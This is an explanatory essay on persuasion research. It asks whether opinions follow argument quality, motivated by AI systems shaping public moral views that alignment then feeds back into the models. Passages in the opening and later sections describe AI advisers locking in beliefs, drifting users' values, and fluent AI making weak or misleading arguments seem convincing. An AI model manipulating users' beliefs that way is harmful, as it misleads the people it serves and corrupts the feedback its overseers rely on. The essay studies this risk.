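# Do people respond to good arguments? Argument quality as a test of truth-tracking opinion change

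## What the test asks, and the background it needs

Persuasion research is the branch of psychology and political science that studies why people change their opinions. Sometimes people hear a good argument and come to think that its conclusion is probably correct. Other causes have little to do with reasons, such as liking the speaker or having heard the claim many times. An opinion poll cannot separate these causes because it records only that opinions changed. Researchers try to separate them with a test of argument quality, which compares how far opinions move after good arguments for a conclusion with how far they move after bad arguments for the same conclusion.

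Conversations with AI give the test a new use. Suppose that for ten years most people in a country talk with AI systems about moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, and a majority comes to think that it is. The companies that build the systems practise alignment, which means training an AI system to act according to human intentions or values. They survey the public and train the next systems to share the new view. People would naturally take the resulting agreement between the AI and the public as a sign that the new view is right, or at least that nothing has gone wrong.

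### Why the agreement is poor evidence

Agreement counts as evidence for a view to the extent that it would have been less likely had the view been wrong. It should multiply the odds that the view is right by the chance of agreement if the view is right, divided by the chance of agreement if the view is wrong. In the meat example both chances are close to one, because the AI helped bring the public to the view and the companies then fitted the AI to the public. The two would have ended up agreeing whatever view the public had reached, so the ratio is about one and their agreement is almost no evidence that the view is right.

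Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls the underlying process "performative target shift", meaning that an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people will later judge its behaviour. His example is a gradual drift toward accepting that AI systems should act on their own. He makes this point conceptually and does not measure the effect. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, give a mathematical version for beliefs about a fact. In their model, many people each gather noisy evidence about an unknown quantity and report a belief to one AI adviser, which pools the reports and broadcasts the result. Each person treats the broadcast as independent information, even though it includes their own report, and so counts the same evidence twice. The adviser then pools these overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

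Whether this ends badly depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Let N be the number of people plus the one AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's report, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI. Qiu and colleagues prove that if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group's belief never settles on the truth. With 100 people and one AI, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. That threshold is low, but the model leaves out things that would help, such as fact-checking and AI knowledge that doesn't come from the users. In real chat logs, the same researchers found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of what users wrote after new GPT versions came out, but in some cases they also found diversity rising over time. The logs are therefore suggestive at most, and a narrower range of concepts in users' messages doesn't by itself show a change in moral views.

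A second model, from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), concerns values. It simulates people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, and the user's values drift toward that estimate. How often people use the assistant depends only on how close the estimate is to their current values, not on whether those values suit their circumstances. The result is what Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap", in which user and assistant stay close to each other and use stays high, but both become poorly matched to the world around them. The trap follows from the usage rule they chose, so the simulation is no evidence that real people are in one. It does show how trust can keep rising while the grounds for it weaken. Real conversations with AI do change minds. Tomašev and colleagues cite an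 experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short AI dialogues cut belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months.

Holding AI systems to the values people had before is no safer than accepting every change, because those earlier values may have been wrong too. *ProgressGym* (2024), a set of benchmarks for AI systems that must follow changing morals, argues that training on human preferences passes on the biases and moral blind spots of the people who supply them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes "reward lock-in", where an AI system keeps someone unnaturally fixed in their present preferences. Developers would need some way to tell which changes are worth following, and they can't tell from a change's size or popularity.

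### Tracking the truth

The test is whether opinion would have moved less if the arguments had been worse. This is a counterfactual question, meaning one about what would have happened had things been different. If the country in the example would have turned against meat just as fast in response to weak arguments, then the arguments did not cause the change.

The idea behind this comes from the theory of knowledge, where Robert Nozick proposed a condition in 1981 to separate knowledge from lucky true belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* says that a person knows a proposition P by a method M only if, were P false, the person would not believe P by that method. Philosophers call this the sensitivity condition. Someone who looks out of the window and sees a tree in the garden satisfies it, because if nobody had planted a tree, they would not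 have come to believe by looking that one was there. Someone who reads the time as noon from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a true belief that fails the condition, because they would still have read the time as noon at five past twelve.

By analogy, an opinion change is *truth-tracking* if it would not have happened, or would have been smaller, had the claim been false or the reasons for it bad. This loosens Nozick's condition by allowing degrees, which suit groups better than a yes or no, and by covering bad reasons as well as false claims.

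The looser version avoids one well-known objection, but it needs its second clause to avoid another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge, chiefly because of what it implies about sceptical scenarios. George, who has hands, satisfies the condition for "I have hands" but fails it for "I am not a handless victim of a deceiving demon", since a victim of the demon would believe that too. Anyone who defends the condition must therefore say that George knows he has hands but does not know he is not a handless victim. This is a serious problem for a definition of knowledge, but it matters much less if the aim is only to find out whether a particular set of conversations would have led people to the same view on bad grounds.

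The other objection bears directly on morals. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths, if there are any, are necessary, which means they hold in every possible situation, as truths of arithmetic do. Then "had it been false that cruelty for fun is wrong" describes no possible situation, and the question of what people would have believed in it has no useful answer. Nozick conceded that his condition does not apply to necessary truths. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, working with a related condition, suggested asking instead whether the same method could easily have led the person to a different belief that is false. The clause about bad reasons avoids the problem in another way, because a researcher can write terrible arguments for a necessary truth and see who is persuaded by them.

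### Two links that can each fail

However, bad reasons differ from false claims, so a test that varies only the reasons can show that opinion change tracks truth only if two conditions hold. People have to respond to argument quality, and the better arguments have to tend to be on the side that is right.

Suppose a town is voting on whether its dam is safe. In one case, the engineers have written an excellent report that correctly finds the dam unsafe, but the townspeople vote with whichever speaker they like best and would have voted the same way if the report had been nonsense. Argument quality goes with truth here, but people don't respond to it. In another case, the townspeople read every page and would reject a sloppy report, but the gauge in the dam wall is faulty, so even the most careful report based on its readings wrongly concludes that the dam is safe. Here people respond to argument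 quality, but quality no longer goes with truth.

A little algebra makes the dependence plain. Take a question with two sides. Let r be the chance that a person sides with the better argument, and t the chance that the better argument is on the true side, and suppose the two are independent. The person ends up on the true side with probability

rt + (1 − r)(1 − t) = ½ + 2(r − ½)(t − ½).

If either r or t is one half, people reach the truth half the time, whatever the other number is. With r = 0.9 and t = 0.8, they reach it 74 per cent of the time. With r = 0.9 and t = 0.4, they reach it 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, and they would do even worse if they became more responsive to arguments.

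An experiment that compares strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion provides evidence about r but not about t. For factual questions, researchers can study t in other ways, such as having an AI argue for true claims and for false ones. For moral questions, there are no agreed correct answers to compare against.

### Does argument favour whoever is right?

*Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017, is a well-known statement of an optimistic view of t. Alexander divides means of persuasion into symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon works equally well for either side, so a side that wins with one has won by coincidence. Violence is symmetric, and so are rhetoric and moving documentaries. A health institute can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose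 cancer came from asbestos. If the film-makers are equally good, the two films should be about equally convincing whatever the facts are. He considers logical debate asymmetric because the side that is right can produce stronger evidence and better moral principles.

Alexander limits the claim to "ideal conditions", which he says may never occur in real life. He requires a debate with no audience keeping score, between two people who have both chosen to take part, respect each other, stay on the subject and accept that they might be the one who is wrong. A private conversation with an AI has no audience, but it is less clear whether the AI could lose the argument. Alexander also writes that logic done right "can only prove things that are true", but a valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, and most arguments about policy or morals rest on evidence that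 merely makes the conclusion more likely. This leaves a weaker claim, that true conclusions should have more good arguments available to them on average and in the long run.

Alexander had already argued against relying on this. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), later reposted on Slate Star Codex, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and finding him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another, so at least some of their theories had to be false. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad in ancient history and should defer to the professors. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, being convinced by an argument is no evidence for its conclusion, and the same logic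 applies to the agreement between AI and public.

This case is awkward for the test because Alexander was plainly responding to something in the arguments. If Velikovsky had written gibberish, he would have put the book down. An experiment comparing Velikovsky's best chapter with gibberish would have found Alexander very sensitive to argument quality, even though he was coming to believe that Venus used to be a comet. Skilled arguers can make an argument sound better than it is. An AI system that can argue fluently about anything may be able to do this to a great extent, at least with people who do not know the subject.

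A later essay, Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), challenges t itself. Alexander suggests that on some questions the easy arguments point one way and the hard ones the other, so more thought takes people further from the truth until they reach the hard ones. His main example is British socialism around 1900. Intellectuals had what looked like overwhelming arguments for it, and the first good economic replies, from Hayek and von Mises, came a quarter of a century later. He admits that the example works only for readers who agree that the socialists were mistaken. The mechanism does not depend on the example, however. People who follow the best arguments they have heard can all go wrong in good faith if better ones do not exist yet.

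### How a persuasion experiment works

Experimenters compare groups because they can't observe the same person both hearing only good arguments and hearing only bad ones. Suppose 1,200 people rate the statement "eating meat is wrong" from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). A computer then randomly assigns them to three groups of 400. One group talks with an AI that gives strong arguments for the statement, another talks with an AI that gives weak ones, and the third, the control group, talks about gardening with an AI. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

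Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions about causes. If people had picked their own conversations, those already inclined to give up meat might have picked the strong arguments, and the groups would have differed from the start. Assigning people at random makes large groups alike on average in everything, including traits no one measured. The control group shows how much ratings would have changed without any arguments, for example because of a news story that week or because people answer differently the second time. Researchers can also subtract each person's initial rating from the later one, which removes much of the noise.

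Suppose average opinion starts at 50 in all three groups and ends at 51 in the control group, 54 after weak arguments and 61 after strong ones. Compared with the control group, weak arguments moved opinion by 3 points and strong arguments by 10. The 7-point difference is the effect of argument quality, so the strong-argument group would have moved less if its arguments had been worse. It would still have moved 3 points, which something other than argument quality must explain.

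Other studies use other scales, so researchers often convert points into a standardised effect size by dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a shift of 10 points is an effect of 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But on a question where people mostly agree and the standard deviation is only 10, the same 10-point shift would be an effect of 1.0, and a reader who saw only the standardised figure might think the arguments had been far more powerful.

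Many of the most informative results are interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Suppose half the people in each group had to memorise a long number during the conversation. If strong arguments beat weak ones by 12 points among people free to concentrate and by 2 points among the distracted, the interaction is the difference between those differences, 10 points. Psychologists who hold that persuasion has two routes, one through thinking about the content and one through surface cues, predict this kind of pattern. Measuring interactions precisely requires larger samples. If people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, a study of 1,200 people has a margin of error of about 2 points either way for the overall 7-point effect of argument quality, and about 4 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's margin to 2 points would take four times as many people.

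## Deciding what counts as a good argument

Anyone who wants to compare strong arguments with weak ones has to decide what makes an argument strong. The easy way, which persuasion researchers have often used, is to try arguments out on people and keep the ones they like. This is a poor way to find out whether opinions follow good reasons, because it counts an argument as good for having persuaded someone.

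### Strong because people liked it

The method comes from the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who developed the *elaboration likelihood model*, a version of the two-route account of persuasion mentioned earlier. *Elaboration* means how much a person thinks about the content of a message, which depends on how willing and able they are to do so. Most cases fall somewhere between the two routes. The model predicts that strong arguments will persuade people more than weak ones when they think hard about the message, and that this difference will shrink when they don't.

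To test the prediction, Petty and Cacioppo asked people to think carefully about various arguments and looked at the thoughts these produced. They called a message strong if the thoughts were mostly favourable and weak if they were mostly unfavourable. They admitted that they had "ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious". This fits their view in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that attitudes "cannot be correct in any absolute sense" and that people can therefore only judge them by one standard or another.

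O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, calls it indefensible to define strong arguments by how well they persuade people who are thinking hard. His 1990 textbook, *Persuasion*, had explained the problem with an imagined experiment in which supposedly strong arguments did no better than weak ones among such people. Petty and Cacioppo could not count this result against their model, because they would have to conclude that the arguments weren't really strong and weak or that the people weren't really thinking hard. O'Keefe compared the claim that strong arguments persuade thoughtful people to the discovery that bachelors are unmarried. *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* extends the objection to other research, such as studies that define a strong fear appeal as one that arouses a lot of fear, and recommends defining messages by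 their own features instead.

The objection applies to only half of the prediction. The definition doesn't guarantee that the gap between strong and weak arguments will shrink when people are distracted or don't care, so an experiment can test whether it does. In *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, Areni describes argument quality in this research as a convenient tool rather than a meaningful concept, and elsewhere credits the definition with helping researchers find out when people scrutinise a message. If a group's opinions change as much after arguments that failed the pretest as after arguments that passed it, the group probably wasn't paying much attention.

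But a pretest can't show whether the attention did any good. Velikovsky's pseudohistory, for instance, would have passed a pretest on readers like Scott Alexander. Hahn (2020) points out in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* that a pretest establishes that some group found an argument strong, but not whether they were right to. She compares inferring that the argument is good to inferring from the litter on a street that people ought to drop litter. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, tested faithful and inaccurate restatements of an opponent's view and concluded that keeping to the standards of fair debate may make a speaker less persuasive.

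Pretests can also let in "weak" arguments that are really arguments for the other side. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) examined the weak arguments in published studies. Some promised a less attractive benefit than the strong arguments did, some promised a result irrelevant to the participants, and some pointed to a result the participants would not want. For example, one of Petty and Cacioppo's weak arguments for a new university exam was that it would make students more anxious. Suppose strong arguments raise support for the exam by 10 points compared with a control group, and the anxiety argument lowers it by 5. A third of the 15-point gap then comes from students taking seriously a reason to oppose the exam.

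### How likely, and how desirable

Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, split argument quality into two components. Most arguments for a policy claim that it will have some consequence. The *likelihood component* (which they called "argument strength") is how probable the argument makes that consequence, and the *desirability component* ("argument valence") is how good or bad the audience finds it. If someone argues that studying harder will raise your grades, the likelihood component concerns whether it will, and the desirability component concerns how much you care about grades.

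They borrowed partly from the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, whose theory treats a person's attitude to something as a sum over its expected consequences:

attitude = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Here p is how probable the person thinks a consequence is, and v is how much they value it. A student who gives higher starting salaries a value of 10, and thinks an exam has a 60 per cent chance of producing them, has 6 points' worth of reason to support the exam. If new evidence halves the chance, 3 points remain. If the chance stays at 60 per cent but the student's value for higher salaries falls to 5, the result is also 3 points, so on this theory both components should matter equally.

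For a test of truth-tracking, how likely a policy is to have a promised effect matters more than how desirable that effect is. If students are told that an exam would raise their salaries, the evidence for that claim can be good or bad, but how much they want a higher salary is a fact about them, not the exam. People who respond only to desirability will support any policy that comes with an attractive enough promise, however badly its advocates support that promise.

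This makes Areni and Lutz's main finding worrying. They asked participants to judge the likelihood and desirability components of Petty and Cacioppo's original arguments, and the participants saw a difference between the strong and weak arguments only in desirability. Areni and Lutz concluded that Petty and Cacioppo had varied only desirability, but the participants may have missed a real difference in likelihood.

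### The Nijmegen study

Researchers at the University of Nijmegen checked this in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002). They began with the 18 original arguments, nine strong and nine weak, all in favour of making American students pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. One strong argument was that grades had risen by 31 per cent at Duke University after it introduced such an exam, compared with 8 per cent at similar universities without one. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman had used arguments of this kind in an experiment reported in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), but had remarked only that the strong ones used statistics and data and the weak ones used quotations, opinions and examples.

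Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, broke each argument into its parts and answered a list of questions about each part. The questions depended on the type of reasoning. The Duke argument is that grades rose because students worked harder and staff taught better, so the judges asked whether there was reason to doubt the rise and whether it could have another explanation. They marked an answer positive if the argument was sound on that point and negative if it was weak. The researchers then sorted the questions into those about likelihood and those about desirability. The figures below are percentages of all the judges' answers, including neutral ones.

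| Answers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, all questions | 89.66 | 71.41 |
| Negative, all questions | 3.10 | 25.30 |
| Positive, likelihood | 54.83 | 35.31 |
| Negative, likelihood | 2.99 | 14.58 |
| Positive, desirability | 34.84 | 36.10 |
| Negative, desirability | 0.00 | 10.73 |

The strong arguments were better by a standard that did not depend on their popularity, as O'Keefe had guessed from reading them. They were also better supported, a difference that Areni and Lutz's participants had missed. But this evidence depends on how far we can trust the two judges. The paper does not report how often they agreed, and the judges could probably guess which arguments were supposed to be weak.

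The researchers then ran an experiment that varied only the likelihood component. Sixty students read a text in favour of an oral exam for graduating students. Half of them read that it would come to their own university the next year, which should have made them think hard about it, and half that it would come to Leiden in about ten years. Every version promised higher grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries. In the weak versions, the researchers damaged the support for each promise:

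- The text reported that grades had risen by 34 per cent at a university with the exam, but added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period.
- The claim that teaching had improved came from a teacher, who had an interest in saying so, and no longer from the education ministry.
- The evidence about salaries came from a single hotel and catering school, where the strong version cited two universities.

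The students spent about three minutes listing their thoughts and then rated the exam. Those who had read the weak version liked the exam as much as those who had read the strong version, even when they expected it at their own university. Of the 302 thoughts they listed, 2 mentioned the planted flaws.

The finding on attitudes is weak evidence by itself. Each combination of text and university had only 15 readers, and an experiment that compares two groups of 15 has about a one in four chance of detecting a medium effect of half a standard deviation. The attempt to make half the students care more also barely worked, since the difference in how involved they said they felt passes the usual threshold of statistical significance only on a one-sided test. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of likelihood.

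The count of thoughts is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a comparison between small groups. Perhaps half of the 302 thoughts came from readers of the strong version, which had no planted flaws to mention, so a fairer figure might be 2 in 150. That is still very few, and the researchers had pilot-tested whether readers could see the flaws. Some students may have noticed a flaw without writing it down, but it's hard to believe that many of them were thinking about the tutorials.

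Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken's follow-up, *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, supports the same reading. They varied likelihood, desirability and the students' involvement separately. Texts were more persuasive when the consequences they described were more desirable, but not when those consequences were better supported. Involvement changed neither result. If people generally read this way, then when both sides promise equally attractive things, a person has close to a one-half chance of siding with the better-supported argument. By the earlier formula, that makes them no better than chance at reaching the truth.

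### What people notice when someone asks

People know what a badly supported claim looks like. In *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017) asked people to make up a strong and a weak argument for a claim, then interviewed them about the difference. Participants also ranked a list of arguments and explained their ranking. They used general criteria, such as relevance, and criteria specific to the type of argument, such as whether an authority has the right expertise. In *Arguing about the likelihood of consequences*, Schellens, Hoeken and Šorm (2014) studied the criteria people use to judge likelihood, because earlier work had found that people were more sensitive to the desirability of consequences than to their likelihood.

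Larger studies have used ratings instead of interviews. In *Arguing about desirable consequences*, Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens presented 30 claims that some consequence was desirable to 235 people with no training in argumentation. Each claim came with an argument from analogy, from authority or from further consequences, and the participants rated how far they accepted it. In studies of this kind, untrained people's judgements largely agree with the criteria in argumentation theory.

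These results are compatible with the Nijmegen ones. An interviewer who asks why one argument is better than another is telling the participant to look for a difference, whereas the Nijmegen students were reading about an exam and thinking about whether they wanted it. A person talking to an AI about eating meat is in a similar position to the students. Evidence that people can assess arguments therefore doesn't show that they do so when they form opinions, but it suggests that a simple prompt to look for other explanations might help, which would be worth testing.

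### Critical questions

The Nijmegen judges' lists belong to a tradition in argumentation theory of testing each type of argument with its own *critical questions*. For appeals to an expert, O'Keefe cites six requirements from the philosopher Douglas Walton. The judgement must fall within the expert's field, and the expert must be a real expert, not just a celebrity. It also matters how authoritative the expert is, whether there is a way to settle disagreements with other experts, whether the expert can support the judgement with evidence, and whether the arguer has interpreted the expert correctly.

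Questions like these give researchers a standard they can publish before showing the arguments to anyone. Researchers can also use them to weaken an argument on purpose. But the questions don't determine how much each answer should count. The Nijmegen analysis weighted every answer equally, so an argument could pass nine questions out of ten and look excellent even if it failed the tenth because someone had invented the data.

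An argument's type is also a poor guide to its strength. Hahn compares "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with the argument that a drug is safe because trials have found no side effects. Both are arguments from ignorance, which textbooks list as a fallacy, yet the drug argument may be a very good one. Its strength depends on whether the researchers ran one trial or fifty and how careful they were, none of which changes the argument's form.

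### Measuring an argument by odds

Hahn and the psychologist Mike Oaksford proposed a standard in 2007 that does say how much an argument should count. They treat an argument as a piece of evidence and ask how far a rational person would change their mind on hearing it. Hahn sets out the calculation with Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief. If C is the claim and e is the evidence in the argument, the rule in terms of odds is

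P(C given e) / P(not C given e) = [P(e given C) / P(e given not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)].

The term in square brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, which was used earlier to explain why agreement between an AI and the public is poor evidence. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the argument (on the right) by this ratio gives the odds after it (on the left). The ratio applies to any claim, not only to claims about a policy's consequences. If nobody has run any trials, "Trials have found no side effects" has a ratio of 1 and is worthless as evidence, because it would be true whether the drug was safe or dangerous.

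The exam argument shows how a flaw lowers the ratio. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of a large rise in grades if the exam works and a 15 per cent chance if it doesn't. The rise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.15, or 4. Now suppose the reader learns that the university also switched to tutorials. Grades might well have gone up without the exam, so the chance of a rise if the exam doesn't work might be 50 per cent. If the chance of a rise if it does work stays at 60 per cent, the ratio falls to 0.6/0.5, or 1.2.

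A reader who starts out 50 per cent sure that the exam works has odds of 1 to 1. An argument with a ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 1, so the reader should then be 80 per cent sure. An argument with a ratio of 1.2 raises them to 1.2 to 1, or about 55 per cent. The extra sentence about tutorials should therefore leave the reader about 25 percentage points less sure than the same argument without it. If the Nijmegen students' attitudes are a guide, the sentence made roughly no difference.

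However, even a reader who responds perfectly to argument quality can show only a small gap between strong and weak arguments if they are already confident. A reader who is 90 per cent sure has odds of 9 to 1. An argument with a ratio of 4 should raise their confidence to 97.3 per cent, and one with a ratio of 1.2 should raise it to 91.5 per cent, a gap of only about 6 points. Researchers who compare groups with different starting opinions need to allow for this.

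Ratios can also be multiplied to combine independent arguments. Eight independent arguments with a ratio of 1.2 each have a combined ratio of 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, so together they are slightly better than one argument with a ratio of 4. If all eight rest on the same study, they are hardly better than one of them alone.

The Bayesian standard has a better claim to a connection with truth than a checklist does. Hahn gives two reasons for accepting it. First, people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept sets of bets on which they are certain to lose. Second, if inaccuracy is measured as the squared distance between a person's confidence and the truth, people minimise it by keeping their probabilities consistent and revising them by Bayes' rule. But the rule starts from the probabilities a person already has, and consistent beliefs can all be wrong.

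The numbers are hard to find in practice. The 50 per cent chance that grades would have risen anyway was a guess. Someone who thinks tutorials make little difference might say 20 per cent, and the ratio would then be 3. The ratio also leaves out desirability, so a student can use it to judge how strongly to believe that the exam will cause anxiety, but not how much to mind. It is even harder to apply to a claim such as "eating meat is wrong", because nobody knows how to estimate the chance of hearing a particular argument if the claim were false. It is much easier to apply to a moral argument's factual premises, such as that pigs suffer on farms.

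### Raters and fact-checkers

Another approach is to ask experts which arguments are good. *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* (Hoffmann and Catrambone, 2023) proposes eight criteria for identifying bad arguments, which trained raters could apply to any subject. Raters can notice things that a fixed list of questions leaves out and weigh one flaw against another, but they can also mistake agreement for quality. In *On being drawn to different types of arguments* (Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen, 2025), 249 participants made more errors when judging arguments whose strength conflicted with their own beliefs about the issue. In three experiments reported in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), prior beliefs affected people's judgements of political arguments more than argument quality did.

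Experts may be less prone to this, but a researcher shouldn't assume they are, especially about politics or morals. It would be safer to recruit raters from both sides of the question, hide who wrote each argument and publish how often the raters agreed.

Ordinary people's ratings are easier to collect and somewhat informative. In *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength*, Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken (2022) found that ratings on an established questionnaire reflected differences in quality that the researchers had built into the arguments, and also predicted whether people accepted the claims. A new measure of people's intuitive reactions failed. But judging arguments by what the audience thinks of them brings back the circularity O'Keefe complained of, and people can give high ratings to arguments that an AI wrote to mislead them.

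Fact-checkers avoid the problem of taste by checking whether each premise is true. This catches invented studies and wrong figures, which a reader who looks only at the reasoning will miss. It doesn't catch true premises that fail to support the conclusion, and it may not catch omissions. If a university had introduced the exam and the tutorials in the same year, an advocate could report the rise in grades, leave out the tutorials and still pass a fact-check. The argument would look better than the Nijmegen researchers' weak version only because it omitted the tutorials.

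A fact-checker also can't mark an argument down just because its conclusion turns out to be false. The engineers' report in the earlier dam example was a good argument until someone found the faulty gauge. Hahn says we can't wait for a final verdict on what is true before measuring an argument's quality, because any such verdict depends on many other beliefs that may also need revising.

A researcher can combine these methods to fill some of their gaps. In the experiment on eating meat, both sets of arguments could claim, at the same length and in the same tone, that farming makes pigs suffer. The strong version might cite several independent studies that found more signs of stress in confined pigs than in pigs kept outdoors. The weak version might cite one farm where the pigs showed signs of stress in the week they moved to a new building. Fact-checkers would confirm the premises and look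 for missing context, and raters who disagree about meat would judge how well each version supports its claim. The researcher would publish a plausible range for each likelihood ratio before collecting opinions. Since both versions describe the same suffering, any difference in their effects would be harder to attribute to desirability. That difference would probably be smaller than the difference in effect between a good reason for an exam and a reason to dread it, so the experiment would need far more than 15 people in a group.

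## Measuring the response to strong and weak arguments

Researchers who have two sets of arguments and a stated reason for calling one set stronger can show each set to a different group of people and compare the results. The results depend a lot on the audience. A student might notice the flaws in a bad argument about her own exams but miss them if the same argument were about someone else's. The elaboration likelihood model is the best-known account of when people notice that an argument is bad.

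### How thinking makes quality count

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but can't examine everything they hear, so they ration their effort. Their example is a message from the Secretary of the Treasury in favour of a tax reform. One man goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and works out what he would pay under the new system. Another supports the reform because he trusts the Secretary, or rejects it because he opposes all tax increases.

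Motivation and ability determine where a person falls between these extremes. Motivation depends on things like whether the issue affects them, whether someone has warned them that the speaker wants to persuade them, and how much they enjoy thinking. Ability depends on whether they can follow the message, whether anything distracts them, and how much they already know. Someone who badly wants to understand a tax reform may still have to trust the Secretary if the details are beyond them.

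According to the model, people with enough of both go through these steps:

1. They compare the arguments with what they already know.
2. This gives them thoughts of their own, mostly favourable if the arguments are strong and mostly unfavourable if they are weak.
3. If they accept these thoughts and remember them, their attitude moves in the same direction.

People who lack motivation or ability have few such thoughts. They may still change their minds if they have a cue to go on, such as an impressive speaker or a long list of arguments. Otherwise they keep their existing attitude. Petty and Cacioppo predict that opinion changes based on cues will fade sooner, be a weaker guide to behavior, and give way more easily to opposing messages.

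Experiments on distraction support the second step, because distraction interferes with people's thoughts without changing the message. According to Simply Psychology's encyclopedia article *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, distraction usually makes a strong message less persuasive, because people have less chance to think of reasons to agree. It can also make a weak message more persuasive by giving them less chance to think of objections, so people who half-listen to a bad argument may end up worse off than people who don't listen to it.

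However, people can think hard about an argument without thinking about it fairly. Petty and Cacioppo allow for biased elaboration, where a person's existing attitude influences which thoughts come to mind. A committed meat-eater could think carefully about every argument against eating meat and find an objection to each one. Despite this elaboration, better arguments might not move them any further than worse ones.

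### The 1981 experiment

Petty and colleagues tested the central prediction on 145 psychology students at the University of Missouri. They told the students that the university's new chancellor wanted advice on policy, and that the psychology department was helping to rate some recorded policy statements for campus radio. Each student then listened through headphones as a man argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

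- **Relevance.** The changes would come in the following year, which would affect the students, or in ten years, which wouldn't.
- **Argument quality.** The tape gave eight strong arguments or eight weak ones of the same total length. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author's had taken an exam like this and now had a prestigious academic job.
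- **Source.** The report behind the tape came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.

This makes eight combinations, with about 18 students in each. The students rated the exam on several scales, which the researchers standardised and averaged into one score. Another 18 students rated it without hearing a tape and averaged −0.18. The averages for the others were as follows.

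| | Next year, Commission | Next year, school class | In ten years, Commission | In ten years, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam was coming next year, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 points on average, and the Commission beat the school class by only 0.1. When it was ten years away, the advantage of strong arguments fell to 0.3 and the Commission's rose to 0.7. Both changes were statistically significant, though the second only barely.

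The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their directions. Relevance raised the advantage of strong arguments by about 0.8 points, with a margin of error, calculated from the published test, of about 0.6 either way. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4. The students for whom the change was ten years away may also have paid some attention to argument quality. Their 0.3-point difference was not statistically significant, but with groups of this size the test could easily have missed a real difference.

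The students remembered more of the strong arguments than the weak ones, 4.2 against 3.2 on average, but the number they remembered had almost no correlation with how much they agreed. This suggests that agreement depended on what they thought of the arguments, as the model predicts. The students also rated how qualified the author was, on a scale from 1 to 11. Replacing the school class with the Commission raised this rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while replacing weak arguments with strong ones raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. Some of the effect of strong arguments on opinion may therefore have come through respect for the author.

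### More arguments or better ones

In an earlier experiment, Chaiken (1980) found that people highly involved in an issue changed their opinions more after hearing six arguments than after hearing two, and that liking the speaker made no difference. Less involved people were influenced by whether they liked the speaker, but not by the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that people can notice that there are many arguments without thinking about them, so the involved people might have been responding to the number of arguments rather than their content.

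Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment varied the number and quality of arguments separately. Students read either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. According to Simply Psychology, only strong arguments persuaded students with a stake in the issue, and adding more weak ones didn't increase those students' agreement. Students without a stake agreed more when there were more arguments, almost regardless of quality.

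Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest a reason. If strong cases usually come with more detail, people may learn from experience to treat length as a sign of strength. The rule is reasonable, but it fails when someone writes nine bad arguments instead of three. Wood and colleagues found that readers who knew more about the subject responded to argument quality and hardly at all to length.

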